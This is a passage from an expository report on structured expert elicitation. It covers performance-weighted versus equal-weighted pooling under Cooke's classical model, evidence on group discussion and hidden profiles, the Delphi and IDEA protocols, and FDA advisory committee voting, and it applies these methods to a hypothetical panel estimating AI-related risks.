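and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. A score of 0.68 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse 68% of the time, so there is no reason to doubt the expert's percentiles. A score of 0.001 means that such a poor result would be very unlikely from a calibrated expert.

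Informativeness compares an expert's distribution with a flat one covering every expert's answers and a margin on each side. If the four intervals take up shares w₁ to w₄ of that whole span, the score for one question is

p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ w₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ w₄)

The analyst averages this over the questions. An expert who simply reproduces the flat distribution scores zero.

### A worked example

Suppose three members of the example panel answer ten calibration questions about past laboratory trials. Each question asks what percentage of novices completed a task. To keep the arithmetic short, the whole span runs from 0 to 100 and each member's ranges are equally informative on every question. All the numbers are invented.

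| Member | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Typical percentiles | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologist | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 10, 30, 60 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 74% |
| First engineer | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 20, 30, 45 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Second engineer | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 25, 30, 40 | 1.46 | 0.000008 | 0% |

The second engineer gives the narrowest ranges, but eight of the ten true values fall outside them, compared with only one for the epidemiologist. Accuracy mostly decides the weights because accuracy scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while informativeness scores seldom differ by more than a few times. Informativeness distinguishes between experts who are about equally accurate.

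Suppose the epidemiologist's distribution for the new AI system implies a 20% chance of a pass, the first engineer's implies 60% and the second engineer's implies 50%. The combined estimate is 43% with equal weights and about 30% with performance weights. If the analyst finds that the pool scores best with a cutoff above 0.10, the first engineer also loses all weight, and the combined estimate is the epidemiologist's 20%.

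A common version of the model recalculates informativeness for each question, so members can reduce their own weight on a subject they know less about by giving a wider range. On a mixed panel, an engineer can give a narrow range for a test score and a wider one for an epidemic. This works only if members recognize the limits of their knowledge.

### How performance weights do on held-out questions

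A method will usually look good on the questions used to set its weights, so a fairer test uses calibration questions that were held back. With ten questions, the analyst can set the weights on eight, test the pool on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran this test on 33 professional studies begun after 2006, with panels of four to 21 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. If the methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in a thousand. The advantage varied widely. In a study of errors by flight crews, the performance-weighted pool scored about 7.5 times as high as the equal-weighted one. In a study of surgical procedures, it scored less than half as high, and it scored lower no matter how many questions the analysts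 used to set the weights.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If each method were equally likely to do better in any given study, a result at least this favorable to performance weights would occur about once in 5.5 million times.

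These wins are on the combined score, which is accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Equal weights were more accurate, with a mean held-out score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower. In the earlier 33 studies, they were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Combining 20% lower accuracy with twice the informativeness gives a score about 1.6 times as high, close to the typical advantage of 1.63 across the 49 studies.

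The accuracy gap is less worrying than it looks, because part of the advantage of equal weights may come from excessive caution. The scores are averages of probabilities from a statistical test, so 0.43 doesn't mean that the pool was right 43% of the time. A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5, or about 0.56 on a test with only two questions. Such a short test barely penalizes ranges that are too wide. A source whose ranges were so wide that they always contained the truth would average about 0.65 on it.

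Still, someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises may reasonably prefer the wider range. If a city is choosing the height of a flood barrier, an upper limit that is too low could cost far more than one that is too high. A company choosing between two similar test procedures may find the narrower range more useful.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Most individual experts in these studies were poorly calibrated. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), only 133 of 516 experts (26%) passed the accuracy test at the 5% level. About 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would pass. A later count in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found the same percentage, with 140 of 530 passing.

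Yet the equal-weighted pools failed the same test in only two of the 49 studies, and the performance-weighted pools in three. Overconfident experts tend to give narrow ranges in different places, so averaging their distributions produces a wider range that is more likely to include the true value. A panel can therefore be well calibrated even if most of its members are not. With equal weights, a panel can get this benefit without writing or scoring calibration questions.

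The benefit disappears if the analyst averages the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their lower and upper limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both ranges and preserves their disagreement. According to Cooke, pools made by averaging percentiles failed the 5% test in 28 of the 49 studies.

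*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* was more favourable to averaging percentiles, based on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. Both results could be right, because economists who follow the same published figures probably give ranges that overlap heavily, and averaging the percentiles then does little harm. Members of a mixed-expertise panel are more likely to give ranges that hardly overlap, so the panel's analyst should average distributions.

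The choice between averaging experts' medians and pooling their distributions also matters for a single best guess. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533 because some had guessed very high, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

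Across 570 predictions, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted pool. The pool's errors were therefore about 39% smaller, although Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights already made errors about 32% smaller than averaging their medians did. Changing from equal to performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and this comparison seems to use the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A panel with little time would gain most by asking experts for ranges and pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians.

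### Clemen's objections

Cooke invented the classical model and co-wrote most of the studies that support it, so independent evaluations matter. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights reward experts for answering each question honestly, and whether the method works on questions not used to set the weights.

The model rewards honesty only over a long series of answers. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the median, gets an accuracy score of 0.55. The epidemiologist in the worked example, whose ranges missed one value, scored 0.68. An expert certain of every answer could therefore raise their score by getting one wrong on purpose. Few experts know the answers well enough to try this, so the practical risk is small.

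*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) argues in defence that scoring each answer separately has a worse fault. For example, two forecasters could each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts imply. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, about 0.08 compared with 0.17 for the first.

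Cooke presents this as a weakness of such scores, but the second forecaster is always on the right side of 50%, and most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer those forecasts. The example also shows a limit of the classical model. Its accuracy score measures whether true values fall inside ranges as often as they should, and does not directly reward telling likely events from unlikely ones.

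To test performance weights on new questions, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to performance weights would occur by chance about one time in five.

Cooke replied by splitting the questions in 13 studies into halves and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of at least 20 such results by chance is about 0.005, not the 0.0012 he reported. Even 0.005 somewhat overstates the evidence, because each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts.

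Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weight, so their pool gives heads a 50% chance. Removing one of the tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the pool then gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Similarly, if a head is removed, the pool gives it only a 32% chance.

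The problem does occur with this coin, but the example depends on an exactly even result. After seven heads and three tails, the first expert would have nearly all the weight whichever toss the analyst removed. The objection may explain part of Clemen's weak result, but it doesn't show that his test was generally biased. Other researchers who removed one question at a time found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke suspect errors in the code, because some of the published scores don't match those from the standard software.

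### Are the differences between experts real?

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, doubt that unequal weights bring much benefit, because expertise is hard to measure reliably. They argue that only experiments can settle the question. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to their criticism, objects that they did not use the large public collection of results.

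That collection can show which formula would have done better on calibration questions, but rarely which did better on the questions the panels were set up to answer, because those answers usually remain unknown. An experiment could use target questions that resolve within a year. It could also give calibration questions to only some of the experts, to test whether knowing they will be scored changes how people answer.

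A related worry is that high and low scores on ten questions are mostly luck. An expert might be tired, or the organisers might happen to choose questions that suit someone else. Cooke and colleagues cite *Averaging probability forecasts* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2018) as one of the papers that raise such doubts.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were only luck by shuffling the answers within each panel. For each calibration question, they randomly assigned the experts' answers to the same number of imaginary experts. An imaginary expert might have an epidemiologist's answer to question one and an engineer's answer to question two. If the differences were only luck, the real panels should look much like the shuffled ones.

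They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each study. By chance, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Chance is extremely unlikely to explain this, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of studies the experts may not have differed in any lasting way.

The shuffling test is good evidence that some people are consistently better at giving ranges, at least within a session. But ruling out luck doesn't rule out the view that equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Ten questions may be too few to measure differences in skill well, and badly measured weights can do more harm than equal ones.

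The ice-sheet study, which had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, shows how unstable the weights can be. When the analysts set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that held-out tests support the method in general but can't confirm any particular set of weights.

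The choice of score also matters. *Probability forecasts and their combination* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) lists this choice among the unsolved problems of pooling, along with poor calibration and forecasters who depend on the same information. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five accuracy scores on 6,864 estimates and found that they behaved differently. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024), differences between questions accounted for more of the variation in performance than differences between experts did.

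The evidence favours performance weights over equal weights when a panel has good calibration questions and someone who can analyse the answers, but the advantage is not large or reliable enough to assume in any one study. Colson and Cooke suggest that a panel has a reason to use equal weights if performance weights do better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on held-out questions.

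### Weighting by title and weighting by score

Giving engineers extra weight for their profession, for example by counting each of them twice, is also unequal weighting, but nobody has tested whether they estimate better than the other panelists. Colleagues' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in the Australian and New Zealand workshops, so a panel's shared view of who the experts are would not be much of a substitute for testing.

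Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, tested a more objective measure of standing. They took seven panels from a study of nuclear accidents and weighted each expert by how many papers by the other panellists cited them. Every method did badly on the soil and plants panel. On four of the other six, citation weights had a better combined score than equal weights. Performance weights did best on all six, but they had an advantage because the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

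Scientific standing was of some use, but it failed badly on the panel about early health effects, where citation weights had an accuracy score of 0.002, compared with 0.09 for equal weights and 0.39 for performance weights. One of the panel's seven experts had no citations from the others, yet removing that person lowered the performance-weighted score from 0.39 to 0.02. An organiser who had invited only the well-cited experts would have unknowingly excluded the member whose estimates mattered most.

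Forecasting research outside Cooke's collection also supports choosing people by their track record. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that the benefits of superforecasting held across the systems it compared, and recommends small crowds selected for performance.

Scoring doesn't necessarily lower an engineer's standing. An engineer who knows the field and gives honest ranges should earn a large weight, which other members can't easily dismiss as a privilege of the job. One who knows the field but gives ranges that are too narrow may earn no weight. Scoring also gives engineers more reason to admit uncertainty than a meeting does, since admitting it there seldom helps anyone win an argument.

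A lay member can't get much weight just by being vague. Suppose the lay member on the example panel answers 5, 40 and 90 to most of the calibration questions and gets the same accuracy score as the epidemiologist, 0.68. Those ranges have an informativeness of only about 0.03, so the product of the two scores is 0.02, a fifth of the first engineer's. But if the first engineer's accuracy were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the lay member would get twice the engineer's weight. That weighting may be right for the pooled number, since a vague range is less misleading than a confident mistake, but it would be a bad reason to stop listening to the engineer, who may still know the most about how the system works.

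The model can also give no weight to experts who scored well, because the analyst looks for the cutoff that gives the best pool, and a few experts are often enough. In the 49 studies, the typical advantage over equal weights was about twofold when one expert received all the weight and 1.4-fold otherwise. A panel of six that reports one person's distribution may have the best available estimate, but the other five could reasonably question why they were asked to take part. Cooke describes such experts as "unweighted" rather than rejected, because the smaller group already captures what they would add. A minister may find that hard to explain to an engineer or to the public.

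The choice of calibration questions can tie the weights to panellists' professions again. Questions about how quickly models improve on programming tests would favour the engineers, while questions about how novices perform in laboratories would favour the epidemiologist. Both sets could be fair, but the resulting weights suit only similar target questions. Capability and risk questions should therefore have separate calibration questions and separate weights, so that an engineer's good record on test scores doesn't determine the panel's estimate of an epidemic. For many AI harms, organisers will struggle to find suitable calibration questions.

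Nearly all the evidence for the classical model comes from panels of specialists answering questions in their own fields, so its advantage may differ on a panel that includes a lawyer and a lay member. It might be larger, because the members' knowledge differs more, or smaller, because no single set of questions is fair to all of them. An organiser can check how much the weighting matters with little extra work by collecting ranges from everyone, calculating the pool with equal weights and with performance weights, and publishing both results. If they are close, the dispute over whose judgment should count most makes little difference to the answer.

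## Private estimates, group discussion and second estimates

Pooling estimates can't spread knowledge among a panel's members. If the six people on the example panel never talk, only the epidemiologist's estimate reflects her knowledge that novices tend to contaminate their samples. Discussion lets all six use that knowledge, but it can also lead them all to adopt a mistake by the first engineer.

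The usual compromise is to collect private estimates, let members exchange evidence, and then collect private estimates again. Whether this works depends on what members say in the discussion and who changes their mind afterwards.

### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

Psychologists call a choice a "hidden profile" when the best option becomes clear only if group members combine facts they hold separately. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four faults, while candidates B and C had four strengths and four faults each. The remaining facts about the candidates were neutral.

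In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all four of A's faults but only two of A's strengths. Different members read about different strengths, so together they still had the complete profile. Each member also read a flattering selection of facts about B or, in some of these groups, about either B or C.

| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after | Groups choosing A |
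|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial profiles favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial profiles favouring B for some members and C for others | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Only seven of the 38 groups with partial profiles chose A, and each of the seven included at least two members who had preferred A before discussion. In the other groups, discussion did not reveal A's merits.

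Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each person on a six-member panel has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all six then has an 88% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁶), compared with 30% for a fact known only to the epidemiologist. After the discussions, students in the groups with partial profiles remembered more of the winner's strengths than before, though most of them had already read about those strengths.

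The experiment made it difficult to share information. The researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, so students had to rely on memory, and arranged the facts so that most members would start with the wrong preference. Nobody knows how often real panels are in that position. But the basic result has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups.

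Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload and selective memory as further reasons groups overlook unshared facts. Written notes should help with both. Warning members that others may know different things is not enough, since Stasser and Titus warned all their students and the groups still overlooked unshared facts. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer of these facts when they believe the question has a provable answer. A forecast has no provable answer when it is made, but parts of it do, so a chair can ask what went wrong in the last laboratory trial before asking how the next one will go.

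### When seeing other people's answers helps

Members can also influence one another just by seeing each other's numbers, without exchanging any facts. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and let them answer each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the average of their group's answers, all the individual answers, or nothing. Those who saw other answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective answer did not become more accurate.

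A simple identity shows how individuals can improve while their average does not:

(group average − truth)² = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose three members estimate what percentage of novices will finish a procedure. They say 20, 30 and 70, and the true figure turns out to be 25. (The numbers are invented.) The result depends on who moves halfway towards the group's average of 40:

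| Who moves | New estimates | New average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20, 30, 70 | 40 | 15 |
| Everybody | 30, 35, 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Only the least accurate member | 20, 30, 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Only the two most accurate members | 30, 35, 70 | 45 | 20 |

When every member revises their estimate, the members' average squared error falls by 350, from 692 to 342. But the variance of their estimates also falls by 350, from 467 to 117, so the group's error stays at 15 points.

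*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), an online experiment with more than 1,300 people, found that seeing other people's answers can make a group's average more accurate. This happened in groups where each person saw the answers of a few others and nobody was more visible than anyone else, because people whose first answers were further off tended to revise them more. In other groups, everyone saw the answers of one central person. Their averages moved towards that person's answer, which improved accuracy only if it pulled them in the right direction. A panel that waits to hear from its best-known engineer resembles the second kind of group.

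Small group discussions can improve accuracy further. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the private first answers. Members of a group could correct one another, while the groups remained independent. A forty-member panel could do the same by splitting into eight groups and averaging their answers. However, the questions were about facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, which people can estimate by reasoning more easily than the chance of an epidemic.

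When people see only each other's numbers, independence seems to matter more. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a website on which users predict companies' earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other users' forecasts, made more accurate forecasts but put less of their own knowledge into them, which made the average less accurate. In experiments that hid this information for randomly chosen companies, the average improved.

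### Which reviewers change their scores

Influence therefore helps a group when its less accurate members revise their estimates more than its more accurate members do. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues studied who changes their judgment when everyone involved is a specialist. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools to review 47 proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Such experiments are valuable because researchers have done little causal work on peer review, as Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*.

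Each reviewer scored a proposal from 1 to 8. The website then showed a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, making them all higher or all lower than the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then change their score. To protect the applicants, the organisers based awards only on the original scores.

Reviewers changed their score in 47% of the 393 reviews in which they saw invented scores. In 30 control reviews, they could also revise but saw no other scores, and none did. Nearly all the changes were of one point, the smallest the website allowed. A reviewer who wanted to move by a third of a point couldn't, so reviewers may have given the other scores some weight in more than 47% of the reviews.

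Women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to change a score, after the researchers adjusted for seniority, stated confidence and other differences. The gap was widest in male-dominated subfields and disappeared where about 60% of the reviewers were women. The most-cited 10% of reviewers were about 24 percentage points less likely than the rest to change a score.

If a panel used the revised scores, men and highly cited reviewers would gain influence because they changed their scores less, but there is no sign that they were more accurate. Men's original scores were about as far as women's from the average of the other real reviewers' scores, and highly cited reviewers were no closer to that average than anyone else. The average is only a substitute for a proposal's true quality, which Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier draft they had no independent way to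 measure.

The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so nobody deferred to a famous name. But people still know their own standing, which may affect how much they trust their own judgment over a stranger's. The reviewers had no way of knowing that the scores were fake, and changing a score isn't a fault in itself. Misha Teplitskiy said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* that it is generally good to take other opinions into account, especially those of serious experts.

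The experiment also comes close to testing whether reviewers defer to technical specialists. The website described the other reviewers either as life scientists in the reader's own area or as "data science researchers". Reviewers changed 47% of their scores in both cases, although the proposals were computational and they might have given the data scientists more weight. There was also no clear difference between reviewers who saw a label matching their own discipline (48%) and those who didn't (46%). With samples of this size, a gap of around ten points could have gone undetected, and some reviewers may not have noticed the label. Still, the result suggests that a technical job title has little effect when people see it on a screen beside a number with no explanation, though it may have more when an engineer is in the room explaining a test.

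Reviewers changed 64% of very high scores but only 24% of very low ones. If six winners were chosen, the revised scores would have kept only two of the original six. The design probably exaggerates the difference between high and low scores, because reviewers who had given the highest scores could only see lower ones. But *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, which reports two field experiments with 369 evaluators, also found that critical scores lowered people's own scores more than favourable scores raised them. On a risk panel, a low number is the favourable one, so it is unclear whether the same effect would raise or lower estimates.

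### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Organisers have designed procedures that try to keep the exchange of evidence while limiting the influence of status. The oldest in wide use is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. It usually works like this:

1. Members answer a precisely worded question in private, so the first speaker can't set a starting point for everyone else.
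2. The organisers send round an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Members can learn from an argument without knowing whose it is.
3. Members answer again in private, so they can change their minds without losing face.
4. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers settle, then take the median or mean. Nobody has to agree to a joint figure.

The summary is the weak point of this process. If it contains only the group's median, members who want to fit in know where to move their estimates but learn nothing about the question. Adding written reasons helps, but members can't easily ask follow-up questions about them.

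The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

| Step | What happens | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each member studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess | Copying the first speaker; giving a best guess without considering how wrong it could be |
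| Discuss | Members see all the estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks why the answer might be higher or lower | Unshared evidence; different readings of the question; one person dominating |
| Estimate | Each member privately gives a second set of estimates | Public pressure to agree |
| Aggregate | The organisers average the second estimates | Bargaining over a joint number |

When estimating a quantity, members also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The organisers can then adjust everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence before averaging them.

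On the example panel, the private estimates average 32%. During the discussion, the lawyer learns that the question is about passing the test, not about whether a regulator would allow the system's release, and the engineers learn about the contaminated samples. In the second round, the engineers estimate 45% and 40%, the economist 30%, the lawyer and the lay member 25% each, and the epidemiologist 20%. The average is now 31%, but the discussion has corrected two mistakes that partly cancelled out in the first average.

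Organisers need the first private estimate to tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind, and the second so that the average reflects what members learned. A facilitator who pushes for agreement can undo the benefit of both. Researchers, including Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have also begun to use the protocol for AI.

### Accuracy before and after discussion

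Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate individuals in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Delphi would occur by chance about one time in 150. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties, but a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in nine. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

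They also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original idea in important ways, such as the members' expertise and the kind of feedback they received. Delphi can do little to spread specialist knowledge if no member has any.

In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on a group much more like a mixed-expertise panel. The 76 participants, who had varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, were randomly divided into eight groups that worked remotely, and they predicted 14 future events and measurements on the reef. Group averages almost always did better than individuals, and the second round improved both individual and group estimates. Hanea and colleagues, in a 2018 paper on performance weights and discussion, also found value in letting experts talk between rounds. Accuracy rose after discussion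 in all six of the Australian and New Zealand workshops too.

Studies that compare two rounds of estimates from the same people can't fully separate the effect of discussion from that of extra time to think, but random assignment can. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. Unlike the users of the earnings website, team members could exchange reasons as well as numbers, and they had months to learn whose reasons proved sound.

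This evidence is stronger for accuracy than for calibration. Members who hear others agree with them may narrow their ranges too far, much as the Zurich students became more confident without becoming more accurate. But in the model in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, experts who follow one another give best guesses that are too similar and ranges that are too wide. An organiser can find out how discussion affects a particular panel's ranges by keeping both rounds of estimates and scoring them separately once the answers are known.

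### Voting in turn and voting at once

Most of these studies used volunteers and questions that mattered little to them. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide evidence from panels with real responsibility. They bring together doctors, statisticians, engineers, patient representatives and others to judge difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices, and the agency usually follows their advice.

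Until August 2007, FDA advisory committee members voted aloud one after another and explained their votes as they went. Since then, they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. In its guidance on voting procedures, the FDA (2008) justified the change by citing research on "momentum", in which earlier votes sway later ones, perhaps without the voters noticing.

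Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how often members had voted against their own assessment to follow earlier votes. Votes can cluster because members copy one another or because the evidence is clear, and simultaneous votes show how much clustering occurs without copying. Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members were willing to do this, but that they did so in only about 9% of sequential votes, or roughly one vote in a committee of 11. The second figure is much lower because members had no reason to switch when earlier voters already agreed with them.

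Newham and Midjord estimate that 55% of temporary members and 38% of regular members are potential followers. They used a statistical model because nobody recorded what members privately believed. The estimates suggest that temporary members may be especially likely to defer to others, which would be a problem for the FDA because it often brings them in for their specific expertise.

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou think the order of voting also affects the discussion beforehand. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting have less need to question them earlier. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they analysed transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. After the change in voting procedure, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between meetings. Members' speaking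 times became more equal, they put more of their questions to one another, and their vocabulary covered a wider range of subjects.

In their analysis, the wider discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining fall was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out herding. Wider discussion and herding could both have contributed, and both are reasons to prefer simultaneous voting.

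Chan and Markou also checked what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the agency's most serious safety label.

| Later event | Approved after voting in turn | Approved after simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
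| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan cites the withdrawal figures and calls simultaneous decisions "more than twice as effective". With only 11 withdrawals, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There has also been more time for safety problems to emerge with older drugs. When Chan and Markou accounted for time on the market, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings was in the opposite direction, but extremely imprecise.

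All the committees switched to simultaneous voting at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. Chan and Markou found similar effects on discussion and voting when they considered only the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. This makes a slow drift in committee habits a less likely explanation. There is fairly good evidence that simultaneous voting changed how members talked and voted, but weaker evidence that it made drugs safer.

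Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the voting minority, even when everyone voted at once. Perhaps early speakers set the terms of the debate, and a late speaker with a different view had too little time to persuade anyone. The study covers only split votes, so it can't show how often late speakers went along with a unanimous committee.

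*Information Aggregation in Debate* (2001) shows that having the least expert members speak first, so that they don't simply repeat the engineers, isn't always the best order. In its mathematical model, members want to appear well informed, so they may hide evidence that contradicts what others have said. No speaking order completely prevents this, and the problem can be worse in a committee of more capable experts. The order matters less if everyone has already written down an estimate and the evidence behind it.

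### What the safeguards cost

Anonymity hides panel members' status, but it also hides useful information about them. Suppose the panel sees only code names, and member B estimates 60% while member E estimates 20%. The others don't know whether B ran the latest trial of the AI system, which would be a good reason to give B's estimate more weight, or whether B's employer sells the system, which would be a reason to be wary of it.

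Private estimates also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wants the public to know which expert holds which opinion, and it has the members' names and votes read aloud soon after each vote. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) connects this demand for openness with suspicions of collusion between experts and drug companies. However, members who expect their estimates to be published under their names may choose numbers that are easy to defend.

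A panel can recover some of the information lost by removing names if it labels each estimate with the source of its evidence. Labels such as "I ran the test", "I read the report" and "I am guessing from similar cases" give the other members most of the information they need. Members can also declare financial interests without giving their names. However, on a panel of six with only two engineers, the others will guess who ran the test.

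Writing down a private first estimate can make panel members reluctant to change it, because they have committed themselves to a number. Some of the effort is also wasted when a member misreads the question. A short session beforehand to agree on the question's wording reduces this waste, as long as nobody mentions a probability.

When panel members vote simultaneously and then explain their votes, the explanations come too late to affect that vote, even if the last speaker mentions a side effect that nobody had considered. Under FDA guidance, chairs should therefore draw out every member's concerns before the vote, and the committee may vote again if it rewords the question. A panel that gives probabilities can more easily hold another round of estimates.

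Some chairs appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured answer. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the crucial facts are more deeply hidden, because an advocate can attack a weak argument but can't supply the epidemiologist's knowledge of contaminated samples.

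Extra rounds also take time from the specialists whose knowledge is scarcest. Those who are busy may give the second round little thought or drop out, and the final average then leans towards the views of members with more time. Organisers can save time by discussing only the questions on which the first estimates differ widely. But close agreement may mean that everyone has overlooked the same thing, so members should still have a chance to report evidence on the other questions. Even a panel with only an hour has time for members to write down a number and a reason before anyone speaks, which takes about five minutes.

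## Estimating AI risks that cannot yet be checked

Most of the evidence on private estimates, discussion and weighting comes from questions whose answers researchers could eventually check. A panel estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic has no past cases, so its organisers can't score members on similar events and have little material for calibration questions.

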